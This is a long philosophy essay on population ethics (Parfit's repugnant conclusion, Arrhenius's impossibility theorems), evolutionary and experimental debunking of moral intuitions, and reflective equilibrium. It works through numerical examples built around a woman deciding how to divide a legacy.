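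Giving up the judgement that B is worse than A can commit us to preferring populations with much worse lives than B's, though it may seem the easiest judgement to give up because a life at 8 is still very good. Suppose that A+ is at least as good as A, which is slightly stronger than saying that it is not worse. Then B is better than A, and the same two steps lead from B to 400 people at 6.4. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 1.07, and this population must also be better than A. This reasoning leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

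Changing the weights doesn't help. Suppose we score each population by a weighted average of its total welfare, counted in hundreds, and its average welfare. If the total gets weight w, the average gets 1 − w, and the scores are:

A = 10  
A+ = 7 + 7w  
B = 8 + 8w

For A+ to be no worse than A, w must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. For B to be worse than A, w must be below 0.25. No weight meets both conditions, and some weights meet neither. At a weight of 0.3, for example, A scores 10, A+ scores 9.1 and B scores 10.4. Someone who picks a weight between the two limits therefore loses two of her three judgements, while someone who picks a higher or lower weight loses only one. No formula that gives each population a single number can keep all three, because it would rank the populations transitively.

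### Impossibility theorems

Several philosophers and economists have nevertheless looked for a better compromise between total and average welfare, hoping to give up only a judgement that nobody would miss. Arrhenius (2000) examines some of these compromises in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, including Yew-Kwang Ng's formula, which multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with each extra person, but by less each time. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100, the factor starts at 1, and each further person adds 0.9 times as much to it as the one before. If two people with a welfare of 1 join her, the score is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × 34, or about 92. If one person with a welfare of −1 joins her instead, it is (1 + 0.9) × 49.5, or about 94. The formula therefore ranks adding one life that is worse than nothing above adding two that are worth living. Arrhenius calls this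 the sadistic conclusion.

Theodore Sider's formula counts the highest positive welfare level in full and each lower one for less. If each counts for half as much as the one above it, two people at 10 score 15. But a person at 13 and another at 5 score 15.5, although their total is lower and one of them is much worse off than either of the first two. Sider himself rejected the formula for this reason.

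When a formula fails, one can still hope that the next will do better. An impossibility theorem rules this out by proving that no ranking at all can satisfy a given set of conditions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves one for five conditions, which, stated roughly, are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
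- A tiny gain for one person does not always outweigh large losses for others, however many of them there are.
- It can be at least as good to lower one well-off person slightly in order to raise enough worse-off people to her new level.
- There is some number of lives of suffering that it is no better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- There is some number of excellent lives that it is at least as good to add as some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

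These conditions are weaker than the judgements in Parfit's paradox. They do not directly rule out the repugnant conclusion, and they allow some pairs of populations to be left unranked. The proof assumes transitivity, but it uses only the order of lives from worse to better, so it does not need a scale on which we could calculate totals or averages.

Arrhenius infers that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. He adds that it seems no moral theory can be justified, since a justified theory arguably has to be consistent. This second claim goes further than his proof, because a theory that rejects one of the five conditions can be consistent, though its defender has to explain why such a plausible condition is false.

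### Which belief to give up

Some philosophers deny that A+ is at least as good as A. Parfit came to doubt that adding people is harmless when their lives would be only just worth living, though the extra people in the table, at 4, are better off than that. Critical-level theories, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding it up. If that amount is 7, A scores 300, A+ scores 0 and B scores 200, which keeps the other two judgements. But adding ten people at 4 then lowers the score by 30, while adding one person in agony at −10 lowers it by only 17, so the theory again implies the sadistic conclusion.

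Ranking populations by average welfare also makes A+ worse than A. Parfit objected by imagining a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and will torture any new children slightly less. More children would raise the average, so on this view people ought to have them.

Other philosophers say that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", a slogan quoted on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. This doesn't resolve the paradox by itself, because it implies that A+ is not better than A, while the paradox requires only that A+ is not worse.

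It is harder to deny that B is better than A+. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defends lexical superiority, the view that some goods are worth more than any quantity of lesser ones. Someone who agrees could say that, at some point on the way down from A, the best things in life disappear and greater equality cannot make up for their loss. But she would then have to find a levelling step that is not an improvement, even though at each one the better-off half lose a fifth of their welfare while the worse-off half double theirs.

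A few philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion. Their case is reasonable, because nobody can picture millions of lives, and it is easy to imagine a life barely worth living as a miserable one, which by definition it isn't. Total utilitarianism, the view that more total welfare is always better, implies this conclusion. It also has a worse implication, that a population of 100 people in agony, with welfare of −10 each, and 20,001 people at 0.1 is better than a population of 100 people at 10. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and avoid this second implication by giving suffering extra weight, but they would still have to reject one of Arrhenius's five conditions.

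### Giving up transitivity

Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox*, and later Stuart Rachels, suggested that "better than" may not be transitive. This has some appeal, because different comparisons may depend on different considerations. The inequality in A+ may not count against it when we compare it with A, since nobody is worse off because of it, but may count when we compare it with B, where the same number of people share more welfare equally. All three judgements could then be true, with A better than B, B better than A+, and A+ not worse than A.

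If each option is worse than some other, and an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then every available choice is wrong. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) argues that this problem remains even if we stop ranking outcomes and talk only about which choices are wrong. We can adapt his argument to the table by raising the first hundred people in A+ from 10 to 11 and adding an option D with 200 people at 8.5.

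- Choosing B is wrong, because D contains the same number of people and all of them are better off.
- If choosing B is wrong, so is choosing A+, which has the same number of people, a lower average and more inequality.
- If choosing A+ is wrong, so is choosing A, because A+ makes the first hundred better off and adds only lives worth living.
- If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D, because people in A have better lives than people in D.

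So all four choices are wrong, and we can conclude this without assuming that "better than" is transitive. The last step is open to doubt with these numbers, but in Arrhenius's own version the people in D have lives barely worth living, which makes the step much more plausible. A person could accept that some situations leave her no permissible choice. Arrhenius finds this implausible because he thinks it must at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly.

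### Doing without a master formula

Thomas Nagel argues in "The Fragmentation of Value" that we should not expect one formula to settle every conflict. He distinguishes five kinds of value: obligations to particular people and institutions, general rights, everyone's welfare, the value of achievements such as art and science, and commitment to one's own projects. He thinks these values have different sources, partly because we can look at the world both from our own position and impersonally, so we have no reason to expect a common unit for comparing them. He holds that we can still decide well by judgement, even when we cannot fully explain why one consideration outweighed another.

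A pluralist of this kind could say that A is better in quality of life and B in total welfare, but neither is better overall. She gives up the claim that B is worse than A, but she can still deny that B is better, which may be most of what people wanted to say. Arrhenius replies that we can stipulate that the populations are equal in liberty, desert and every other value apart from welfare. This does not address pluralism about welfare itself. But several of his conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, so a pluralist who calls those two populations incomparable rejects a condition.

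Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality needs general principles at all, a position called particularism. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, then on Dancy's view I have no reason at all to return it to you. If he is right, the woman cannot give duty to kin a weight of 0.4 in every decision, because how much kinship matters may change from case to case. But particularism doesn't remove the paradox, because the three judgements are about particular populations, and the only general principle needed to derive the contradiction is transitivity.

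### Competition and contradiction

Nagel's values compete when a person cannot fully satisfy all of them. The woman's duty to kin and her concern for strangers can both be genuine, but she has only one legacy, so she has to trade one off against the other, by a formula or by judgement. More money would ease this conflict, but it could not reconcile the claims that A+ is worse than A and that A+ is not worse than A. Those claims contradict each other even if she never has to choose between populations.

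Whether one intuition competes with another or contradicts it can depend on how she states it. Equal concern could mean "Strangers' needs count as well", which leaves room for a duty to kin, or "Kinship in itself gives nobody a stronger claim", which does not. If she means the latter, giving duty to kin any weight above zero already rejects equal concern, so weights of 0.4 each are not a neutral compromise.

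She can still use weights to express how confident she is in statements that contradict each other. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of each of Parfit's three judgements and 90 per cent sure that "better than" is transitive. At least one of these four claims must be false, so her doubts about them should add up to at least 100 per cent, but they add up to only 40 per cent. If she wants to be equally confident in all four, she can be at most 75 per cent sure of each. At least one would still be false, and she would need some way of revising her judgements to decide which.

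## Should an intuition count for less once its origin is known?

A person whose intuitions contradict each other needs some reason to doubt one more than another. Learning where an intuition came from might give her one. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Here is one about the woman with the legacy and her sense of duty to her relatives:

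1. People feel that they have special duties to relatives because natural selection favoured ancestors who helped their relatives.
2. Selection would have favoured those ancestors whether or not there really are such duties.
3. If a process would have produced an intuition whether or not it was true, the intuition is poor evidence unless something else supports it.
4. So, without other support, the feeling that we have special duties to relatives is poor evidence that we have them.

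This doesn't show that she owes her relatives nothing. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) distinguishes a reason to think a belief is false from a reason to stop relying on whatever supported it. If he learnt that evolution or culture had produced his intuition that incest is wrong, he would have a reason not to rely on it, but no evidence that incest is permissible.

Evolution also gave us eyesight, and we don't distrust eyesight for that reason. Huemer distinguishes perceptual beliefs from values by how each helps an animal survive and reproduce. Selection favoured accurate beliefs about where predators are, because animals that got this wrong were eaten. Values mostly set an animal's goals, and an animal that cares about its own offspring leaves more descendants whether or not its offspring are what really matters.

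### Street's dilemma for realists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, extends this reasoning from a few suspicious intuitions to our values as a whole. She starts from the claim that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. Realists then have to explain how that influence relates to the independent moral facts they believe in.

If the realist says that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to the moral facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values had turned out mostly true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral facts. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that people who felt they ought to look after their children left more children.

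Street thinks we should give up realism, but she doesn't conclude that we know nothing about right and wrong. Her reason is that anti-realist theories can accept all the non-rational causes of our values. If what is valuable depends on what we value, evolution helped to determine the moral truths and did not hide them from us.

Some realists argue that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail. David Copp holds that moral truths are grounded in the rules that would let a society meet its basic needs, such as stability and cooperation. If he is right, selection for cooperation would have pushed our moral beliefs roughly towards the truth.

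Other realists appeal to a "third factor" that explains both the moral belief and the moral fact, without supposing that the fact caused the belief. In David Enoch's version, the third factor is that survival is good. Evolution gave us beliefs that promote survival, and since survival is good, many of those beliefs are true.

Street's answer to Copp applies to Enoch too. Copp finds his theory of what morality is about plausible because he has an evolved mind, so it isn't surprising that the theory agrees with his evolved beliefs. This is a fair complaint, but it may also count against trusting our eyesight, which we can't check without looking at things. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, describes a common response of this kind. If Street's argument refutes realism about what we have reason to do, it also seems to refute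 realism about what we have reason to believe. That second conclusion is much harder to accept, because it means that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street's dilemma whether a single normative claim is true or false. He concludes that Street has added nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge.

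The reply I find most useful for someone with conflicting intuitions is to question how much evolution explains in the first place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of human trafficking. People who think it is wrong can point, for example, to the suffering it causes and the way it violates its victims' rights. A realist can say that these features make trafficking wrong, and that people believe it is wrong because they have noticed them.

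Street objects that reflection only tests some evolved judgements against others, so the judgements we test with are as contaminated as the ones we test. But she assumes that evolution has shaped all our moral judgements, which realists deny. Realists in turn assume that there are moral truths for reflection to find, so neither side has given the other an independent reason to change its view.

The woman with the legacy can decide before this dispute is settled. If Street's argument discredits all three of her intuitions equally, she should multiply her weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 by the same number. Rescaling them to add up to 1 then returns them to their original values. An argument about the origins of her intuitions could change her decision only if it discredited some of them more than others.

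### Debunking some intuitions and sparing others

The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered trolley cases. Thinking about pushing a man off a bridge tended to activate areas involved in emotion, while thinking about flipping a switch produced more activity in areas involved in deliberate thought. Greene suggests that we inherited an alarm reaction to close-up violence, which is older than complex reasoning. He thinks this reaction produces many deontological judgements, which condemn some acts even when they would have the best results, and that people then invent principles to justify it. Consequentialist judgements, which depend only on results, come more from reasoning in his view.

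Peter Singer drew on this work in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005). He wrote that, if later research confirmed Greene's results, we might conclude that Greene had "explained away" the puzzle of why the two cases seem so different.

Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, rejects two ways of filling in Singer's argument. The first is that an emotional response can't be evidence that an act is wrong, because it can't make the act wrong. But a thermometer is evidence of a room's temperature even though it doesn't make the room hot. The second is that emotions are often a bad guide, as when people feel disgust at the sight of open-heart surgery. But those people don't usually have the intuition that the surgeon is doing something wrong, whereas the emotion about pushing the man comes with an intuition that pushing him is wrong. The two emotions may therefore differ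 in their value as evidence.

To debunk the intuition about pushing, Greene has to show that it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a test in which someone flips a switch that knocks the man off the bridge. If this seems as wrong as pushing him, closeness can't explain the intuition. Greene and his colleagues later tried a similar case with a trapdoor, and many more people approved of dropping the man than of pushing him. So physical force seems to explain part of the reaction. But we still need a moral judgement, which brain scans can't provide, to conclude that physical force is morally irrelevant.

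Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer use debunking to defend impartial utilitarianism. They argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves, their families and their friends, but not why anyone believes that everybody's good counts equally. They think people reached this principle by reasoning. If so, the woman could give less weight to favouring kin without giving less to equal concern.

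Guy Kahane and other philosophers doubt that anybody can confine the argument like this. A utilitarian has to start from something, usually the belief that suffering is bad, and it is easy to see why evolution would have made us believe that. William FitzPatrick has sketched an explanation of impartiality as well. Early humans lived in small groups and met few outsiders, so a tendency to sympathise with everyone would have done them little harm. Later generations reasoned about consistency and extended this sympathy to the whole world. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that those generations found good reasons for impartiality. But people who believe in special duties to their families can also say that they found good reasons for those duties by reflecting on them.

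Cofnas (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that all these explanations are speculative accounts of how a belief could have arisen. If such an account is not enough to debunk a belief, the argument against partiality fails, and if it is enough, impartiality is open to debunking too. Cofnas thinks it is enough, because it means we don't need moral facts to explain what we believe.

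He also distinguishes an inherited feeling from a moral rule. The adults from Israeli kibbutzim may have felt an aversion to sex with the people they grew up with, but a taboo on incest is about siblings and applies to everyone. For this reason, Cofnas believes researchers have misinterpreted the kibbutz findings. Similarly, an urge to help my own children is not yet a belief that all parents have a duty to help theirs.

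Cofnas's choice between "enough" and "not enough" may be too simple, because some evolutionary explanations have better evidence than others. Hamilton's rule and the research on siblings support an evolved preference for kin, while FitzPatrick offers his explanation only as a possibility. The woman could reasonably discount her sense of duty to kin more than her equal concern for strangers, but her equal concern is also open to doubt.

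### Huemer's revised common sense

Huemer is a realist who thinks that all moral knowledge ultimately rests on intuition. One might expect him to defend common-sense morality, as W. D. Ross did. But he accepts much of the case against intuitions and uses it to decide which of them to keep. He proposes four rules:

- Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't rely heavily on any single one.
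- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong to one culture, or that praise one's own society and condemn others.
- Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

He compares this to choosing a jury. A court excludes the defendant's relatives because they might judge badly, without having to prove that they would.

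Street charges that we only test bad judgements against other bad judgements. Huemer replies by imagining a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number two of them agree on is almost certainly right. Likewise, even if only a third of our intuitions were accurate, we might recognise them because they fitted together.

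Agreement among intuitions is evidence only if the intuitions were formed independently, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence only if they haven't talked to each other. Preferring one's children, being loyal to one's group and ranking humans far above other animals also fit together quite well, but Huemer himself says evolution may have encouraged all three. He therefore needs his other rules to remove the likely biases before he counts how many intuitions agree.

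Huemer applies the rules to conventional sexual morality and would reject most of it, apart from general principles such as benevolence and respect for others. People have strong feelings about sex, their views vary with time and place, and evolution can explain several of the views that don't vary. He thinks an initial feeling that a practice between consenting adults is wrong should hardly count as evidence.

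He also compares intuitions by how general they are. Judgements about particular cases are open to emotional, cultural and evolutionary bias. Very abstract principles are less open to it, because our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning and cultures seldom teach an official view about, say, what gives a being rights. But people tend to accept a general principle after thinking only of typical cases. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins fire at the same man, and the first bullet kills him a moment before the second would have. The first shot caused his death, even though he would have died without it. Principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both problems.

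Huemer puts the most trust in what he calls formal intuitions. These rule out some combinations of moral views but don't themselves evaluate anything. One is that "better than" is transitive. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. He thinks we can see why such principles must hold, and that neither self-interest nor evolution is likely to have produced our intuitions about them.

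Huemer's principle can still have surprising results. Suppose one action would reduce Ann's welfare by 1 unit and raise Bob's by 2, and another would reduce Bob's by 1 and raise Ann's by 2. Many people believe it is wrong to harm somebody in certain ways just to give others a slightly larger benefit. If both actions harm people in those ways, each is wrong, and by Huemer's principle it is also wrong to do both. But doing both leaves Ann and Bob each better off by 1. Huemer suggests we may have to give up the belief about harm, though he admits that its defenders have possible replies. One they might give is that the first action is no longer a forbidden kind of harm if the second accompanies it.

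Some of Huemer's formal principles are more disputable than they look. One is that an outcome improves if we add something valuable to it without adding anything bad or making anything in it worse. In Parfit's paradox, this supports the claim that A+ is better than A, unless the inequality in A+ is itself bad. If we accept that claim, transitivity and the judgement that B is better than A+, we have to give up the belief that B is worse than A. But an intuition can be free of the biases Huemer lists and still be false, so someone who finds that belief more obvious than the principle may wonder why she should trust the principle more.

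### Debunking by cultural history

A debunking argument can also start from culture. Huemer notes that many societies have accepted slavery, infanticide and polygamy, and most of their members probably didn't find these practices obviously wrong. In one ethnographic database, 1,045 societies had at least occasional polygamy and 186 were exclusively monogamous. If being born elsewhere would have given me the opposite intuition, I need some reason to think that my own culture's intuition is the correct one.

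A realist might find such a reason in the direction of moral change. According to Cofnas, Huemer has argued elsewhere that societies around the world are converging on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people are discovering these values are correct. Cofnas offers two other causes. Many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, because they benefit from them. And as societies grow richer and more advanced, they suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathise. Since Cofnas thinks evolutionary explanations can also debunk moral beliefs based on empathy, he concludes that neither cause tracks moral truth.

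Self-interest is a good explanation of why people demand rights for themselves, but a poorer one of why people who owned no slaves and could never become slaves campaigned against slavery. Cofnas needs empathy to explain that. But a realist can say that empathy is how we find out that other people's suffering matters. Depending on peace and prosperity also doesn't obviously make an intuition unreliable. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue that people become more tribal when they perceive a threat from outsiders and more inclusive when they don't. If fear distorts moral judgement, as Rawls's conditions for considered judgements suggest, safety might help people judge well.

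Cofnas says only that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism. The trend therefore supports liberal values only weakly, and its causes are weak evidence against them.

### Testing judgements directly

The history of an intuition is hard to reconstruct. Psychologists can instead change something that shouldn't matter and see whether people's judgements change with it. The forum post *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews many of these experiments.

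In studies of order effects, participants judge the same stories in different sequences. The order hardly affects some judgements, but it does affect judgements about harder cases, and people seem more likely to become stricter as they go along than more lenient. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge may then be harsher about flipping the switch. Most of these studies were small, often with about 30 people in each group. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 324 philosophers alongside much larger groups of other people, and found order effects of similar size in every group. The order of the stories also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is awkward for Huemer, because it suggests that moving from cases to principles doesn't always remove bias.

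Wording can matter too. Lewis Petrinovich and colleagues described the switch case to some people in terms of who would die and to others in terms of who would be saved, although the outcomes were the same. In samples of 361 and 60 people, the wording made a large difference. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues later combined 146 similar experiments. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With an effect of 0.22, a random person who read one wording would give a higher rating than a random person who read the other about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if wording had no effect.

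Describing an act differently can shift the average judgement even if most people's answers stay the same. If 60 per cent approve of an act under one description and 40 per cent under another, the description may have changed the answers of only 20 people in every 100. Joanna Demaree-Cotton used this sort of reasoning to reanalyse studies of framing, and argued that most of the judgements would have been the same under either description. This is an estimate, because in most of the studies each person saw only one version, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

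The best-known experiments are on disgust, and their results have held up worst. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a particular word, such as "often". The participants then read about Dan, a student who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of them judged that he had done something wrong, and one wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something." Other researchers induced disgust with a foul smell, a dirty room or a film clip, or made people feel clean by having them unscramble words about cleanliness.

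One of these cleanliness studies had only 20 people in each group. When David Johnson and colleagues repeated it with about 115 in each, they did not find the effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of disgust and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. There is therefore little evidence for discounting a moral judgement because someone made it in a dirty room.

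These experiments give a reason to trust intuitions less in difficult cases and when a small change in wording reverses them. But they can't show that a stable intuition is true, since many people throughout history would have approved of slavery however the question was worded.

### If there is no truth to track

The complaint that evolution doesn't track independent moral facts has no force for an anti-realist, who doesn't believe such facts exist. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares moral feelings to a taste for chocolate. A person who learns how the brain produces pleasure, and realises that she could have been wired to enjoy elephant dung, doesn't have to stop liking chocolate. He adds that without her genes and experiences there would be no "her" to have values. A value's arbitrary origin therefore doesn't necessarily make it a bias that she should try to remove.

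An anti-realist doesn't have to keep every value she happens to have. Huemer claims that anti-realists can't make large revisions to their moral attitudes, because on their view there is no independent moral truth that a bias could lead them away from. But a person can find that she doesn't endorse some influence on her judgements. If she called an act wrong only because of the order in which she read two stories, she can treat that as a mistake by her own standards.

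In the blog post *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which of the influences that shaped us to embrace and which to reject as errors. At one extreme, a person could embrace them all, including every accident of mood and wording, and look for a complicated theory that makes her choices consistent. At the other, she could see herself as a product of natural selection on both genes and culture, and take winning at selection as her core value. Anything in her that didn't help her descendants last would then be an error.

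Most people want something in between, but Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for where to draw the line. He finds it hard to accept every random influence, so he leans towards natural selection. In reply, a reader asked him to compare two futures. In one, his descendants evolve into small, mindless rodents, which friendly aliens carry all over the galaxy. In the other, he has far fewer descendants, but they are intelligent and live on Earth. The rodents are much more successful by the standard of natural selection, but hardly anyone would prefer them.

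The example shows that a process can shape our values without becoming something we value. Hanson is right that this leaves no formula for separating a person's real values from accidental ones. The person has to ask which values she still cares about when she knows how she got them, and two people with the same history could answer differently.

### How much less?

Suppose that, after reading this, the woman with the legacy decides to trust her sense of duty to kin less, and leaves her other two weights alone. If she cuts the weight on kin by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.36, giving everything to her relatives still scores highest, with 5.2 against 4.76 for distant strangers. If she cuts it by half, to 0.2, giving to the strangers scores higher, with 4.6 against 3.6. (The weights no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them wouldn't change the order.) The two options score the same at a cut of about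 22 per cent.

She can't work out from Huemer's rules or Singer's argument whether to cut by more or less than that. The experiments don't help either, because they measure how far judgements move when the wording or order changes, and her feeling for her relatives might not move at all and still be a product of natural selection. She has a reason to lower the weight, but she would have to choose the size of the cut herself, and that choice would determine who gets the money.

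## What does reflective equilibrium do when intuitions conflict?

The woman with the legacy had a reason to put less weight on her duty to kin, but no way to tell how much less. Many moral philosophers would advise her to stop looking for a number and instead revise her judgements and principles until they no longer conflict. This method is called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who test a principle against examples are probably using it even if they don't mention it.

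### From logic to ethics

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies a rule of inference in logic. We might justify a rule by pointing to the good inferences it allows, but we would probably justify those inferences by citing the rule. Goodman accepted this circularity. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Once our rules and inferences agree, they support each other.

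Rawls gave the method its name and used it to defend his theory of justice. In his version, considered judgements replace accepted inferences, and moral principles replace rules of logic. He treated some convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as fixed points that any acceptable principle has to fit. But he called them provisional, so a person could give up even these. He also thought that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from "that verdict was unfair" to "nobody deserves their talents".

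Rawls distinguished a narrow equilibrium from a wide one, and Norman Daniels later developed the wide version. To reach a narrow equilibrium, the woman would look for principles that fit most of her present judgements and revise the few that didn't fit. The principles would describe her moral sense, much as a grammar describes a language, and leave most of her prejudices intact. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, any of which could lead her to change her judgements. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, since she would ideally consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

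Daniels added that background theories must have some support apart from the moral judgements they are used to defend. Suppose the woman defends favouring relatives by appealing to a theory that societies collapse without strong family loyalty. If she believes this theory only because family loyalty seems right to her, she has counted one judgement twice.

### One conflict, step by step

Suppose she begins by writing down her reactions to the legacy. One is that her cousin deserves nothing, but she notices that she is still angry with him for missing the funeral, so she sets it aside. Four judgements survive:

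- A stranger's pain is as bad as her brother's.
- An official who hands out public money must not favour his own relatives.
- A father should feed his own child before an equally hungry stranger's child.
- She may give the whole legacy to her relatives.

She then tries the principle "Everyone's needs count equally". It fits her judgements about pain and the official. But it gives the father no reason to feed his own child first, and it conflicts with her judgement about the legacy, because the strangers need the money far more than her relatives do.

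Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four things a person can do when an intuition conflicts with a principle. She can keep the principle and ignore the intuition, change the principle, keep the principle but allow cases to depart further from it than before, or set the case aside and return to it later. All four are legitimate, and the method doesn't determine which to choose. She could go by how confident she is in each belief, but someone else with the same beliefs might be confident about different ones.

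Suppose she changes the principle. She now thinks officials must count everyone's needs equally, but private people may favour their relatives with their own money. This fits all four judgements. She then tests it on a new case, in which her brother wants a second boat and the same money would save several strangers' lives. Buying the boat seems wrong to her, so she revises the principle again to let people favour their relatives unless strangers need the money much more. Her judgement about the legacy no longer fits the principle, and this time she gives up the judgement.

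This process has left her with a limited right to favour her family. If she had given up her judgement about the legacy as soon as it conflicted with "Everyone's needs count equally", she might have kept that principle, and the case of the boat would have seemed to confirm it. She would then have had to explain away her feeling about the father, perhaps by saying that children do better when parents look after their own. In a wide equilibrium she would also ask whether an evolutionary explanation of that feeling gives her a reason to trust it less.

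Either way, the result is not an average, because she drops some intuitions altogether and keeps others in full.

### Turning it into a formula

Critics have long complained that words such as "fit" and "coherence" are too vague to guide anyone. In reply, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. A person in the model has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. She wants to improve three things: how well the theory accounts for her commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful she stays to the commitments she started with. Her position gets a score on each, and the overall score is a weighted average:

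Overall score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. If n is the number of questions at issue, the three scores are:

Account = 1 − (misfits ÷ n)²  
Systematicity = 1 − ((principles − 1) ÷ sentences the theory implies)²  
Faithfulness = 1 − (losses ÷ n)²

A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one misfit. An implication of the theory that the person has no view on counts as 0.3 of a misfit. A loss is a starting commitment that she has dropped or reversed, and there is no penalty for adding new commitments. A theory with a single principle always gets 1 for systematicity. Because of the squares, the first misfit adds only a small penalty and each later one adds a larger penalty.

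Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on seven abstract sentences. The table keeps the pattern of implications between them but replaces the sentences with invented ones about the legacy. The example assumes that the woman's relatives are not among the neediest people.

| Sentence | Implied by "family first"? | Implied by "equal concern"? | Her starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should put their relatives first | Yes | Implies the opposite | None |
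| Everyone's needs count equally | Implies the opposite | Yes | Accepts |
| A father should feed his own child before an equally hungry stranger's | Yes | Leaves open | Accepts |
| She should give the whole legacy to her relatives | Yes | Implies the opposite | Accepts |
| She should help her brother if he is the neediest person of all | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| She should give the legacy to whoever needs it most | Implies the opposite | Yes | None |
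| A stranger's pain is as bad as her brother's | Leaves open | Yes | None |

Her starting commitments are inconsistent, because she accepts both that everyone's needs count equally and that her relatives should get everything. In the model, she first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest overall score. Then she holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The process must end, because no step can lower the score and there are only finitely many positions.

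She first chooses "family first", which conflicts with only one of her commitments, then adjusts her commitments to match it, which means denying that everyone's needs count equally. Account and systematicity are now both 1. She has given up one starting commitment across seven questions, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980, and the overall score is 0.998. If she adopted "equal concern" and everything it implies, she would give up two starting commitments, the ones about the father and the legacy. Faithfulness would then be about 0.918 and the overall score 0.992.

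So the model resolves her contradiction and her relatives get the money, but only because more of her starting commitments happened to agree with "family first". The calculation doesn't test whether she was right to accept those commitments. If she had also started with the judgement that a stranger's pain is as bad as her brother's, each principle would require her to give up two commitments, and both positions would score 0.992. The computer breaks ties at random, so chance would decide who gets the legacy.

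The method therefore still uses a weighted average, but the weights apply to criteria for a good moral position instead of to intuitions. Beisbart and colleagues think some weights are unavoidable because the criteria conflict. As they note, the right weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium means, depend on the topic, or be chosen by each person. If each person chooses, the method covers more of the ways people actually change their minds, but it gives less guidance and may look arbitrary.

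In this example, the outcome is less sensitive to the new weights than to the old ones. When she averaged her intuitions, cutting the weight on kin by about a fifth changed who got the money. In the table as it stands, the same position wins as long as all three weights are above zero and account counts for more than faithfulness. If faithfulness counts for more than account, the best-scoring position is one in which she adopts "family first" and still accepts that everyone's needs count equally. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, because the theory contradicts one of her commitments.

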